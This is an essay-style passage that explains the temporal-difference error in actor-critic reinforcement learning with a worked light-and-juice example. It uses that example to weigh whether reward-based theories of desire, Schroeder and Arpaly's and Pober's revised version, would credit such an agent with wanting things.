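# The temporal-difference error in actor-critic agents and the dopamine signal in reward theories of desire

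## How an actor-critic agent learns, and what the reward theory of desire says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour by trial and error, guided mainly by a number, the reward, that scores each step. In one common design, the actor-critic, the agent has an actor that picks actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. Both learn from the temporal-difference (TD) error, which measures how much better or worse things have just gone than the critic predicted.

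In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that certain neurons in the midbrain of monkeys fire in a pattern that looks much like this error. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning and motivation across large parts of the brain. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, in 2004 and later with Nomy Arpaly, argued that to want something for its own sake is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, and that in humans and other animals this is the system that releases dopamine.

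If wanting consists in having such a learning system, and an actor-critic program computes much the same signal as the animal version of that system, then perhaps the program wants things. Whether this argument works depends on exactly what the program computes and exactly what the theory of desire requires.

### The algorithm

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever learns and decides, and everything else is its environment. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, points out that modellers often count even parts of the agent's own body as environment. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the environment then supplies a new state s′ and a reward r. The reward is a number, and in a program the designer chooses the rule that produces it to specify what the agent is supposed to achieve.

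The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over time, which may mean passing up some now for more later. Researchers in the field often go further. Haas quotes their reward hypothesis, the claim that everything we mean by an agent's goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. This is a proposal about how to set up learning problems, not a theory of desire, and one can accept it without believing that any program wants anything.

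Later reward usually counts for less than earlier reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, handles this: a reward one step further off counts γ times as much, two steps further off γ² times as much, and so on. The value of a state is then the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards, given the way it currently acts:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Reward and value often differ. In Haas's example, grinding coffee beans almost certainly isn't rewarding in itself, but it has a high value because it is a necessary step toward drinking the coffee, which may be rewarding in itself.

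The critic starts with an estimate of the true values (from here on, V means the estimate) and has to improve it. Temporal-difference learning does this during the episode, by correcting each prediction in light of the next one, rather than waiting until the episode is over and adding up the reward. Haas borrows an illustration from Richard Sutton, one of the originators of the method. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday she gives 60%. She could wait until Saturday to score Monday's forecast, or she could lower it straight away, on the grounds that Tuesday's forecast rests on better information.

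This works because correct values have to agree with each other. If V were right, the value of the present state would equal, on average, the reward about to arrive plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. A persistent gap between the two sides means that the estimates are wrong somewhere. The TD error is that gap, as it shows up on a single step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, the paper that made the comparison with dopamine famous, call the temporal-difference error a "surrogate prediction error". It stands in for the real error, the difference between the prediction and all the reward still to come, which can't be calculated yet. One drawback is that V(s′) is itself only an estimate, so the critic corrects one estimate with another, slightly later one (this is called bootstrapping). Another is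 that the method assumes the present state contains everything relevant to what will happen next. Schultz and colleagues list this as one of the approach's two main assumptions, the other being that the goal of learning is to predict the discounted sum of future reward.

The critic then moves its estimate for the state just left by a fraction of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The step size α sets how much a single experience changes the value estimate. This form of the update suits a critic that keeps a table with one entry per state. A critic that uses a neural network instead adjusts its weights in the direction that raises V(s), by an amount proportional to δ.

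The actor is a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state and depends on some adjustable parameters θ. Its update is

θ ← θ + βδ∇ln π(a|s)

with β as the actor's own step size. The gradient term, ∇ln π(a|s), is a direction: it picks out the change in θ that would most increase the log-probability of the action the agent has just taken. The error δ then settles whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. After a positive error the action becomes more likely in that state, after a negative error less likely, and after an error of zero nothing changes.

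The same δ updates the critic, to improve its predictions, and the actor, to change what the agent does. In this basic version of the algorithm, reward and value affect learning only through δ. A reward of 1 that the critic fully predicted therefore changes neither part, but a step with no reward can change both if it leads to a better state than the critic predicted.

(Some algorithms learn a policy and a value function together and still have no critic in the strict sense. They wait for the full return and use V only as a baseline to compare it with. A critic proper uses its later estimates to correct its earlier ones, and the behaviour that makes the TD error interesting to neuroscientists depends on this.)

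### A light, a delay and a drop of juice

A small example makes the behaviour of δ easy to follow. A light comes on (state L), a delay follows (state D), and then a drop of juice arrives, with r = 1, and the trial ends. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and let all values start at 0. The light arrives unpredictably, so nothing beforehand gives it away, and the moment before the light keeps a value of 0 throughout. (A purist could object that with γ = 1 waiting costs nothing, so that even idle time ought to acquire value in the end. The usual simplification is to count reward only within a trial, and idle time belongs to no trial.)

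The agent computes an error three times in each trial: when the light comes on, when the light goes off and the delay begins, and when the juice arrives.

On trial one, V(L) and V(D) are both 0, so neither the light nor the move from L to D produces an error. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, because the juice was unpredicted. The critic then raises V(D) by half the error, to 0.5.

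On trial two the light still produces no error, but the step from L to D now does, before any juice arrives. The agent moves from a state with value 0 to a state with value 0.5, so δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and V(L) rises to 0.25. At the juice the error has fallen to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because V(D) is already 0.5.

On trial three, the light produces an error for the first time, of 0.25. The step from L to D gives an error of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the juice gives one of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. With more trials, the error moves earlier until all of it occurs at the light.

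| Trial | δ at light onset | δ from L to D | δ at juice | V(L) afterwards | V(D) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Three | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Then, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In every trial with juice, the three errors add up to 1, because with γ = 1 each value enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The values cancel and only the reward is left. In this set-up, learning can therefore only move the error earlier, not remove it. The error stops moving at the light because nothing predicts the light.

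If the juice fails to come after long training, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Nothing has happened in the world, so the negative number comes entirely from the critic's expectation. This shows how δ differs from reward, since δ has fallen from 0 to −1 while the reward has stayed at 0.

Schultz and colleagues found a similar shift, from the juice to the cue that predicts it, in recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons.

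Schwartz's (2020) lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972, an influential account of how animals learn that a signal predicts food. Like temporal-difference learning, it updates predictions using the difference between actual and predicted reward, but it makes the comparison only once, at the end of each trial. Applied to the light and the juice with the same step size, it produces errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on the first three trials. These match the juice column of the table, but the rule never produces an error in the other two columns. It can explain why a response to juice fades as the juice becomes predictable, but an error when the light comes on requires a rule that compares successive predictions within a trial, as temporal-difference learning does.

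Both rules imply that an agent learns nothing from a fully predicted reward, and animal experiments support this. In blocking experiments, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows the pair as before. The rat still treats the light as a sign of food, but as Schultz and colleagues describe it, the sound ends up predicting nothing. In the example, the reason would be that the errors after light onset have already fallen to 0, so the agent has no error from which to learn about the sound.

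The path the error takes during learning depends on the version of the algorithm. Many versions keep a fading record of recently visited states (an eligibility trace) and use each error to update all of them. If the trace didn't fade, the juice on trial one would raise V(L) and V(D) to 0.5 each. The errors on trial two would then be 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the middle error would never appear. The end point is the same, so comparisons between δ and a brain signal are more reliable at the start and end of learning than in between.

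Now suppose the juice comes only if the agent presses a lever during the delay. At first the agent presses half the time, and it happens to press on trial one. The juice arrives, δ = 1, and the critic raises V(D) from 0 to 0.5, as before. If the actor chooses between pressing and not pressing by the standard soft-max rule (which turns a preference score for each action into a probability), with β = 0.5, the same δ raises the probability of pressing from 0.5 to about 0.62. Much later, when the agent presses almost every time and the critic's prediction of the juice is almost complete, the error at the juice is close to 0. The agent keeps pressing because its behavior at that stage depends on parameters that past errors have shaped, and hardly at all on the current error.

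### What philosophers take a desire to be

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge to if she can't do it right away, enjoy the thought of tea, find her mind returning to it, and judge that tea seems like a good idea. Theories of desire agree on all this but differ over which of these things, if any, makes it true that she wants tea, and which just usually accompany wanting.

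Across the theories, an intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means. The same desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake but also because he would lose sleep otherwise. This distinction resembles the one between reward and value in the algorithm, with the juice wanted for itself and the light wanted only as a step towards it. The two distinctions may be the same, but the resemblance doesn't show that they are.

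A standing desire is one that a person has even while it is inactive in her mind, and an occurrent desire is one that is active now. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the nature of desire, Lauria and Deonna (2017) give an example of each. Throughout his life, even when he is asleep, Romeo wants Juliet to fare well, while Sam wants to smoke a cigarette right now. Some philosophers think that only occurrent desires are real desires, and that what we call standing desires are just dispositions to produce them. But standing desires seem to explain things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's kitchen counter catches Nora's eye because she already wanted to know what tea there was, though she wasn't thinking about tea. The issue matters for the algorithm because some of its quantities persist from one trial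 to the next and others last for a single step.

The three families of theories below explain desire in terms of action, pleasure and reward-based learning. They bear most directly on an actor-critic agent, and each points to a different part of it. Some philosophers instead hold that to want something is for it to seem good, to have one's attention drawn to reasons in its favour, or to have enough of the typical signs of desire together.

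**Action.** Most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desire is fundamentally a motivational state. Lauria and Deonna call this the main dogma about desire and complain that people rarely defend it in detail. In Michael Smith's version, to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring p about. The reference to belief excludes tics, such as a woman's disposition to stutter when she doesn't want to. But it doesn't exclude Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves make him serve that way even though he doesn't want to double-fault. There also seem to be desires that no action could serve, such as the desire never to have been born, though a defender of the theory can reply that these are only wishes. An actor-critic agent has dispositions to act, all of them in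 the actor. It is much less clear that it has the beliefs Smith's theory requires, because the bare policy maps states to probabilities of actions and doesn't represent what the actions will bring about.

**Pleasure.** On the simplest theory of this kind, to desire p is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that p and displeasure when it seems that not-p. Galen Strawson supports a view like this with imaginary creatures, the Weather Watchers, who want the sun to shine but have no disposition to do anything about it. If such creatures are possible, a disposition to act can't be essential to desire. Strawson also holds that desire must involve consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states closest to it. The main objection is that people are usually pleased because they got what they wanted, which suggests that pleasure is an effect of satisfied desire, or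 a representation that the desire has been satisfied, rather than the desire itself. No quantity in the equations above is labelled as a feeling, so a pleasure theorist will attribute desires to the agent only if one of its quantities turns out to be pleasure.

**Reward-based learning.** Schroeder instead treats desire as a natural kind, whose nature science has to discover, and asks what in the brain is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and habits of attention that people associate with wanting. His answer is the system that releases dopamine. He takes that system's output to be a form of unconscious learning, and pleasure to be one of its further effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the theory as the view that to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. The theory develops an earlier proposal by Fred Dretske. One advantage it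 has over the other two families is that it can treat a desire's strength as constant while the desire's effects on behaviour and feeling vary. For example, an exhausted mother does less for her child than she would when wide awake, but it sounds wrong to conclude that she wants the child's welfare less.

The drawback of the learning theory is that it allows for some very odd desires. A creature could want sunny days, in Schroeder's sense, without feeling good about them, feeling bad about clouds, or tending to do anything about the weather, as long as representations of sunny days drove its learning in the right way. Critics find this hard to accept because everything people ordinarily know about desire has to do with acting and feeling. Schroeder's side can answer that ordinary knowledge of a thing is often a poor guide to what it is, but accepting that answer requires a good deal of trust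 in the science. The actor-critic agent is especially interesting here because it is quite close to the case the critics consider absurd. It learns from reward and presumably feels nothing, although it does act.

If the learning theory is true, an actor-critic agent can want something only if some part of it plays the role that the dopamine system plays in an animal. The algorithm divides the relevant jobs among three quantities. The reward r makes the juice count as a good outcome, but it comes from outside the agent. The value function V belongs to the agent and persists between trials, but in the example it assigns value to the light and the delay and never to the juice, which ends the trial. The error δ changes the agent's dispositions and is the quantity that the dopamine signal resembles, but in a well-trained agent it is 0 when the juice arrives. Which of these, if any, plays the role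 that the reward theory gives to the dopamine system?

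## The view that a desire is what the learning system counts as a reward

Schroeder presented the original reward theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). In both books, a desire is a connection inside a creature from its representation of some outcome to a signal that makes it learn. The nearest thing in the agent would be a connection from a representation of the juice, through r, to δ, so none of r, V and δ is a desire by itself.

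### The definition

In the 2014 version, to desire P for its own sake is to constitute P as a reward, where "reward" is a technical term. Pober (2024), who quotes both books closely before defending a rival theory in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains that something is a reward in this sense if it triggers reinforcement learning. A creature needn't have worked for it. Schroeder's earlier wording, that a desire is "a representational capacity contributing to a reward or punishment signal", also covers aversions. Arpaly and Schroeder assign aversions to a punishment system that runs alongside the reward system, whereas an actor-critic agent has a single channel, in which things to avoid have negative values of r.

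Their example is Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. He sees the partner approach and takes a matching step back, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward for him, and he becomes more likely to step back at that point in future. He probably wants the smile because it signifies something else, such as his partner's approval, which he wants for its own sake.

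The signal can strengthen dispositions to perceive as well as dispositions to move. In *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (2005), the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, writes that he can't make out the pattern of Braille dots in an elevator. Blind readers can, because success at reading has rewarded the fine discrimination it requires. *Can Machines Have Desires?* (Tan 2019), an undergraduate thesis in computer science and philosophy at Brown University, describes an experiment in which Bao, Chan and Merzenich played rats a tone and then stimulated the dopamine-releasing cells in their midbrains. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to process that frequency better. When the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there, the cortex did not reorganise.

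For Schroeder, to desire something is to be so organised that representations of it, if they occur, will contribute to the reward signal. The desire is not the burst of dopamine activity itself, because the burst is over almost at once and could at best be an occurrent desire, while the theory is about standing ones. Pober compares this organisation to a light bulb connected to a switch. Representing the outcome flips the switch and the learning signal is the light, but the bulb and its wiring are still there when the light is off. He adds that this state is a fact about how the parts of the system fit together, and that it may underlie a disposition but isn't itself one.

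### Radioman and the Weather Watchers

Much of the case against the action theory rests on examples such as Warren Quinn's Radioman (1993), who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If a desire is just a disposition to bring something about, then Radioman wants the radios on, which seems wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder can deny that he wants them on, because Quinn gives him a disposition but no learning signal.

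Suppose the designer of the juice agent waits until it presses the lever almost every time, then deletes the critic, the reward and the update rules, leaving only the policy. The agent will keep pressing the lever as before in familiar conditions, but according to the reward theory it no longer wants the juice, if it ever did. This follows from the same reasoning that explains what is wrong with Radioman, though some people will find it odd.

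Strawson's Weather Watchers present the opposite case, desire without any disposition to act. They can't move, but sunny days fill them with hope and cloudy ones with despair. One might reply that they are disposed to act but lack the means. Tan answers that nobody can be disposed to do what they have no ability to do, or else humans would be disposed to photosynthesise. A defender of the action theory can also say that the Watchers only wish for sun rather than desire it. Tan responds that when someone who has been wishing for a thing discovers a way to get it, only their belief about their options changes, because they already had the favourable attitude.

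This is a decent argument against the action theory, but it gives the reward theory less support than Tan suggests. Strawson gives the Weather Watchers feelings but doesn't say whether they also learn from reward. If they don't, they are as much a counterexample to Schroeder's theory as to anyone else's. Tan says they constitute sunshine as a reward, but her evidence is their delight in it, and on the reward theory delight is only a usual effect of desire.

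Tan cites an experiment by Lamb and colleagues (1991) on heroin addicts in hospital as evidence against the pleasure theory. Each week the addicts received a fixed dose of morphine without being told how large it was. To keep getting it on Thursday and Friday, they had to press a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did this for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which subjects in a separate study rated as worthless, but not for saline. So people will work hard for something that gives them no pleasure they can report. But the only sign that the small dose was a reward is that they worked for it, so an action theorist can accept the whole result.

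### Looking for the common cause

The positive argument treats desire as a natural kind, like water. People knew water as the clear, drinkable stuff in rivers long before they knew it was H₂O, and Hilary Putnam argued that a liquid with the same surface properties but a different composition wouldn't be water. Likewise, on this view, desire is whatever turns out to cause its familiar effects. In *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder describe intrinsic desires as brain states that commonly, but only contingently, cause impulses to act, feelings, and changes in things like attention.

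Part of the evidence that the dopamine system is this common cause comes from movement. As Tan recounts, dopamine-releasing cells send signals to the dorsal striatum, a structure that helps produce voluntary movement. Extreme forms of Parkinson's disease kill these cells and leave the patient paralysed, and reflecting on what it would be best or right to do doesn't restore movement. Many of the drugs that cause pleasure also act at least partly through these cells.

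Carolyn Morillo concluded in 1990 that dopamine release in the reward system is pleasure, and that episodes of pleasure are desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists evidence for Schroeder's view instead: rats that have lost their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting on the system. If so, dopamine release is only one cause of pleasure, and the system's distinctive product is learning.

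Critics can grant nearly all of this and still resist the last step. The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* (2014) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that desires may need the dopamine system to reach action, and adds the evidence that rats genetically engineered to have no working dopamine system starve unless someone feeds them or gives them caffeine. But it doesn't follow that all desires are located in the dopamine system, any more than it follows that everyone who crosses a bridge lives on it. Some desires might come from judgments about what would be best. This objection seems right, because the Parkinson's evidence shows that the system is necessary for action, which Schroeder himself doesn't consider essential to desire.

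Whether an artificial agent can have desires also depends on what sort of natural kind desire is. If it is a kind of brain tissue, no program can have desires. But Arpaly and Schroeder require only that scientists find a natural kind useful, at the relevant level, for explaining, predicting and controlling psychological phenomena. Pober defines the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the computation between them, which mammals carry out with dopamine circuits. Tan agrees that it would be arbitrary to exclude creatures with different machinery. On this reading, the agent lacks most of the familiar signs of desire but might still have its inner nature, the reverse of Putnam's false water.

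### Where the desire would be in the agent

In Pober's comparison, the TD error corresponds to the light, and the update rules and the rule that gives a reward for juice together correspond to the wiring. The agent needs the error because otherwise nothing would make r a reward. If r only went into a log file, the designer could still call it "reward", but juice would leave the agent unchanged.

This also explains how the agent could still want juice that it fully expects. After long training, the juice produces no error when it arrives, but its absence would produce an error of −1. Its arrival therefore still makes a difference of 1 to the error, as it did on trial one. Schroeder's definition requires that representations of P *contribute* to a learning signal, and they can contribute even when something else cancels their effect.

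The actor matters too. Without it, the agent is only a critic that predicts, a sort of Weather Watcher without feelings. Suppose this critic receives r = 1 on sunny days, its estimates start at 0, and someone then reverses the sign of every reward. Each value and each error changes sign, but the critic otherwise works exactly as before, so nothing about it would settle whether it wanted the sun or dreaded it. With an actor, the sign matters because it determines which actions become more likely. This suggests that a signal that only corrects predictions isn't enough for desire. It doesn't show that desire requires bodily action, since a creature that can't move might have other dispositions for the signal to strengthen, such as the tuning of the rats' hearing.

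### Tan's pole-balancing agent

Tan's thesis makes the argument for machine desire directly, with an agent that has to keep a pole upright on a cart by moving the cart forwards or backwards. Her critic assigns each of the two actions an expected reward, V₁ or V₂, and the actor is more likely to choose the action with the higher number. After acting, the agent compares the reward it received with the reward it expected from that action:

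δ = r − Vᵢ

A positive error raises Vᵢ and so makes the same action more likely in similar circumstances. Tan points out that the order of subtraction is essential. If the agent computed Vᵢ − r instead, and still raised Vᵢ after a positive result, it would come to favour actions that had returned less reward than expected. Because r comes first, she argues, it contributes to a positive learning signal, so the model constitutes r as a reward. If the reward theory is right, the model can then plausibly have desires.

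Tan's error leaves out the value of the next state, which the standard algorithm includes, and this seriously limits what the agent can learn. Suppose the juice agent has to press a lever to turn on the light, and juice follows after the delay, as before. Pressing itself brings no reward. With Tan's error, the agent expects 0 from pressing and receives 0, so the error is 0 on every trial and it never learns to press. With the TD error, if the agent happens to press on the first two trials, the light has a value of 0.25 by the third, and pressing then produces an error of 0.25. Balancing a pole requires this kind of learning, because a push can seem harmless at the time and still bring the pole down several steps later.

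Tan's critic also scores individual actions, whereas a standard critic scores states and leaves the preferences among actions to the actor. In her version the error adjusts an estimate, and behaviour changes only because the actor's choice depends on that estimate. Correcting the critic helps her argument, because the standard error also adjusts the actor directly, strengthening or weakening the disposition to act, which is closer to what Schroeder describes.

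Putting the missing term back is more awkward. In δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), the reward still has a plus sign, but so does the value of the next state. By Tan's reasoning the agent would then constitute the light as a reward just as much as the juice. Schroeder's account of intrinsic desire can deal with this. As Leonard Katz explains it in his 2005 review, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire*, an intrinsic desire is a representation that can keep sending reward signals independently of its continued association with anything else. The light fails this test. If the designer withholds the juice for long enough, V(D) falls towards 0, and V(L) follows it. The juice passes, because it earns r = 1 whenever it comes back. With that restriction, Tan's argument carries over to the standard algorithm. (It would be too quick to conclude that the agent wants the light as a means to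 juice. Pober warns against equating learned cues with instrumental desires, since a cue may only be a sign that something desired is on its way.)

The more serious problem is Tan's conclusion that the agent constitutes *r* as a reward. On the theory, a creature constitutes an outcome P as a reward, where P is something it represents, such as a partner's approval. In the agent, *r* is the number that registers the outcome. Saying that the agent desires *r* is like saying that Juan desires whatever quantity in his brain records the smile. An agent could want its own reward number, but only if it represented that number as an outcome and the representation earned it further reward. Tan uses Nicholas Shea's theory of content to argue that the agent's internal quantities represent something, but she examines only *r*, *V* and *δ*, and none of these represents the pole.

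The obvious candidate for P is that the pole is upright, and the agent does receive the pole's angle as an input. But the environment usually computes r from the actual state of the pole, not from the agent's input. If the agent had a faulty sensor that always read "upright", r would still drop when the pole fell. Juan's learning signal, by contrast, depends on what he takes himself to see, so a grimace that he mistook for a smile would presumably produce it too. In the standard agent, the agent's representation of its situation affects δ only through V, which corresponds to expected reward, and Pober's rival theory locates desire in expected reward.

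Tan's description avoids this problem. In her version, the critic itself computes r from the new state of the pole, which would supply the missing connection between representation and reward. This is another departure from the standard algorithm, and it matters to the argument because an agent that calculated its reward from its own inputs would satisfy Schroeder's definition much better than one that received a number.

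### Radioman with a reward system

Pober points out in a footnote that Radioman could easily be given a reward system that produces the right kind of signal only when he turns on radios. By the definition, he would then want to turn on radios, although he might be no better able to explain why he does it. Pober thinks it is fair to worry about whether the theory can handle this case, and leaves the question for other work.

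Like an agent with one task, the modified Radioman has a learning signal that responds to a single sort of outcome, and he develops habits that produce it. Anyone who says that the agent wants juice because of its learning signal must say the same about Radioman and radios. It is also unclear how to measure the strength of either desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a learning theorist could use the amount of learning that satisfying a desire would cause. Doubling the actor's step size β doubles the change that a given error makes to the policy, but the faster learner does not seem to want juice twice as much. If a second drink earned r = 0.5, one could say that the agent wanted it half as much as juice, whatever the step size, but this comparison is impossible for an agent with only one reward.

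Intuitions about the modified Radioman are hard to trust because readers picture a man, and a man's reward system would normally affect much more than his later dealings with radios. He would probably feel some pleasure when a radio unexpectedly came on, and he might start noticing radios in shop windows. He would then look like someone with an eccentric hobby, and it seems natural to say that such a person wants the radios on. A fair comparison with the agent has to remove these effects and leave only a signal that strengthens the tendency to turn radios on.

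Sinhababu's post describes similar creatures, the Creatures of Habit. They have the same kind of reward system as humans and can represent outcomes, but they only produce tics. A tic grows stronger when it happens to come just before a rewarded outcome. Even if they believe that doing A would bring about B, and B is a reward for them, they never do A unless it is a tic they have already learned. They seem to Sinhababu to have no desires. The bare actor-critic agent is in much the same position, except that it also lacks the beliefs, because it doesn't represent what its actions will bring about.

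Sinhababu pairs them with the Unconditionable, who are born able to do everything that humans have to learn through reward. They act on their beliefs to get things, feel happy when they succeed and disappointed when they fail, and can't learn from reward at all. They seem to want things, and if they do, a reward system isn't necessary for desire either. Sinhababu admits that these are intuitions and that he hasn't yet argued that the power to cause action and pleasure is essential to desire, rather than incidental to it as clearness is to water.

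Schroeder doesn't deny that the theory has consequences of this sort. In his Stanford Encyclopedia entry on desire, he grants that learning-based theories have the least *a priori* credibility of those it covers. He suggests that a defender can either distrust ordinary ideas about desire or hold that ordinary thought already treats desire as a natural kind, which might lack its familiar features. Both replies are coherent, but both depend entirely on the natural-kind argument. The actor-critic agent can't independently support the theory, because anyone who isn't already convinced will see it as another Creature of Habit.

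### Other objections

Katz thinks that the natural-kind argument equivocates between two meanings of "reward". In experimental psychology, a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour. In ordinary speech, it is something a person deserves or has knowingly worked for. The second sense is clearly linked to desire, since it's hard to reward people with things they don't want. But reinforcement learning theory is only about reward in the first sense. If the two senses refer to different things, we can discover the nature of reinforcement without yet learning anything about desire.

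This applies to Tan as well. One of her arguments for the theory is that if Yuko surprises her girlfriend with tickets to hike the Inca trail, and the girlfriend hates the heat, Yuko has failed to reward her. That is true in the ordinary sense of "reward". It doesn't show that the girlfriend's desires consist in what reinforces her behaviour, let alone that they have anything to do with a number a programmer has named "reward". The theory doesn't need this double meaning, but without it, the evidence about common causes is the only support left.

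Katz also objects to Schroeder's account of hunger. Because the desire for food rises and falls with appetite, Schroeder treats it as merely instrumental, serving an unconscious standing desire to keep things like blood sugar near their set levels. Katz finds it a stretch to say that this balance is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. The objection is a good one. It arises because the theory treats real desires as stable and explains away whatever varies, which is also what makes the theory attractive in other cases.

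Goldman (2017), in *What desires are, and are not*, rejects the search for a single essence of desire. He argues that Arpaly and Schroeder's account gives neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for desire, and that it explains less than a cluster account. On a cluster account, several criteria together are enough for a paradigm desire, but no single one is necessary or sufficient. He also does not think that the concept of desire must be reduced to neuroscience to survive in a mature psychology. A cluster account would give a vaguer answer than Schroeder's about the juice agent. The agent learns from reward and acts in ways that tend to produce it, but it would be far from a paradigm case because it has few if any feelings and no thoughts that keep returning to juice.

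Addiction is a problem for the theory. Addictive drugs artificially stimulate the dopamine signal, so the theory seems to imply that an addict's desire for the drug will grow enormous and that her indifference to everything else will make her a paradigm of bad character. People don't usually judge addicts that way. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, a parent who leaves infants in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine seems somewhat less wicked than one who does so to watch a football match. They argue that the addict's desire is weaker than it looks, because some of her behaviour is habit and her reward system predicts far more reward than the drug delivers, which produces cravings out of proportion to the desire.

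The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people can often stop a tic once they notice it, but noticing an addiction doesn't weaken it. The reviewer adds that craving may simply be how a strong desire feels when it goes unsatisfied. Arpaly and Schroeder can maintain their position only by separating the reward that the system predicts from the reward that it receives, and identifying desire with the response to received reward. But then much of what drives the addict to the drug, before she has taken any, is not part of her desire for it.

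## The view that a desire is what the learning system expects to be rewarding

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desire is a natural kind and that desires are states of the reward system, but he disagrees about which states. He describes the system as constantly computing two "streams", the reward the animal is receiving now and the reward it can expect a moment later. Arpaly and Schroeder place desires in the received-reward stream, whereas Pober places them in the expected-reward stream. On his revised reward theory, to desire P is to expect, through that stream, that P will be rewarding.

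### Marge and Homer

Pober introduces the idea with two cases. Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves the taste, and orders them on later occasions. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a boy. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Plausibly, Marge's reward system expected no reward and produced a positive learning signal at the first taste, while Homer's expected a large reward and produced a negative one.

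On the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along, and Homer hadn't wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Pober thinks both verdicts are wrong. It is more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire at the party and that Homer very much wanted the bar until he bit into it.

He also suggests how Arpaly and Schroeder could reply. Perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Perhaps Homer wanted a certain taste and falsely believed that the bar would provide it. People often don't know exactly what they want, so a theory may reasonably credit them with desires they never suspected. The reply is coherent, but it means that Homer, with his mouth watering, wants the bar in his hand only as a mistaken means to something else. Pober doesn't rest his theory on these intuitions.

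The cases also clarify what kind of expectation he means. Marge's expectation that she would hate frog legs was a belief, whereas Homer's showed when he salivated. He counts an expectation as a desire only if the reward system computes it. Someone could therefore believe that a holiday will be wonderful without wanting to go, or want a cigarette that she believes will make her sick.

Rats can be in a position similar to Marge's. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment in which Balleine (1992) trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. He then made some of them hungry and tested them all without giving them any food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others, unless they had already tasted the food while hungry. The food would presumably have been more rewarding to a hungry rat from the start, but the rats' behaviour depended on what they had learned about it. This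 supports Pober's claim about what moves an animal to act. It doesn't settle what the animal wants, since Arpaly and Schroeder can say the rats wanted the food more but didn't know it would satisfy them.

### The timing argument

Pober's main argument is that people try to get things before they have them, so whatever causes the trying must be active beforehand. The received-reward stream responds to juice only when the monkey gets or drinks it, too late to cause the lever press. The expected-reward stream responds as soon as a light signals that juice is available. So of the two, only the expected-reward stream can contain the occurrent desire that makes the monkey press.

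Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is about standing desires, so Pober has to extend his argument to them. He holds that an occurrent desire just is the activity of a standing one. If standing desires belonged to the received-reward stream, they would always become active too late. He concludes that a standing desire for P is a lasting readiness of the reward system to produce a learning signal in response to things that predict P. A monkey wants juice if its reward system responds in this way to signs of juice. The look of the desired thing can itself be such a sign. Pober cites Roy Wise's observation that the yellow skin of a banana becomes a predictor of reward once an animal has learned what bananas taste like.

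The further step is open to doubt, because a standing state can explain behaviour that occurs before the state is activated. A woman may avoid peanuts because she is allergic to them, though she would have an allergic reaction only if she ate one. Arpaly and Schroeder could similarly say that the way the monkey's reward system responds to juice explains, through past learning, why the monkey now expects juice and presses the lever. Pober can answer that motivating action is the most typical thing desires do, whereas nobody thinks an allergy's job is to motivate. That is a fair answer, though Schroeder would deny that motivating action is essential to desire.

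### What the actor does with the critic's values

In the actor-critic agent, the value function V is the obvious candidate for expected reward. After long training, V(L) and V(D) are both 1, and they stay at 1 between trials, as a standing desire should. The desire would become active when the light comes on and the agent moves from a state with value 0 to one with value 1. The error δ revises the desire. On Pober's theory, the desire for juice lies in the system's response to things that predict juice, so it doesn't matter that the critic never assigns a value to the juice itself.

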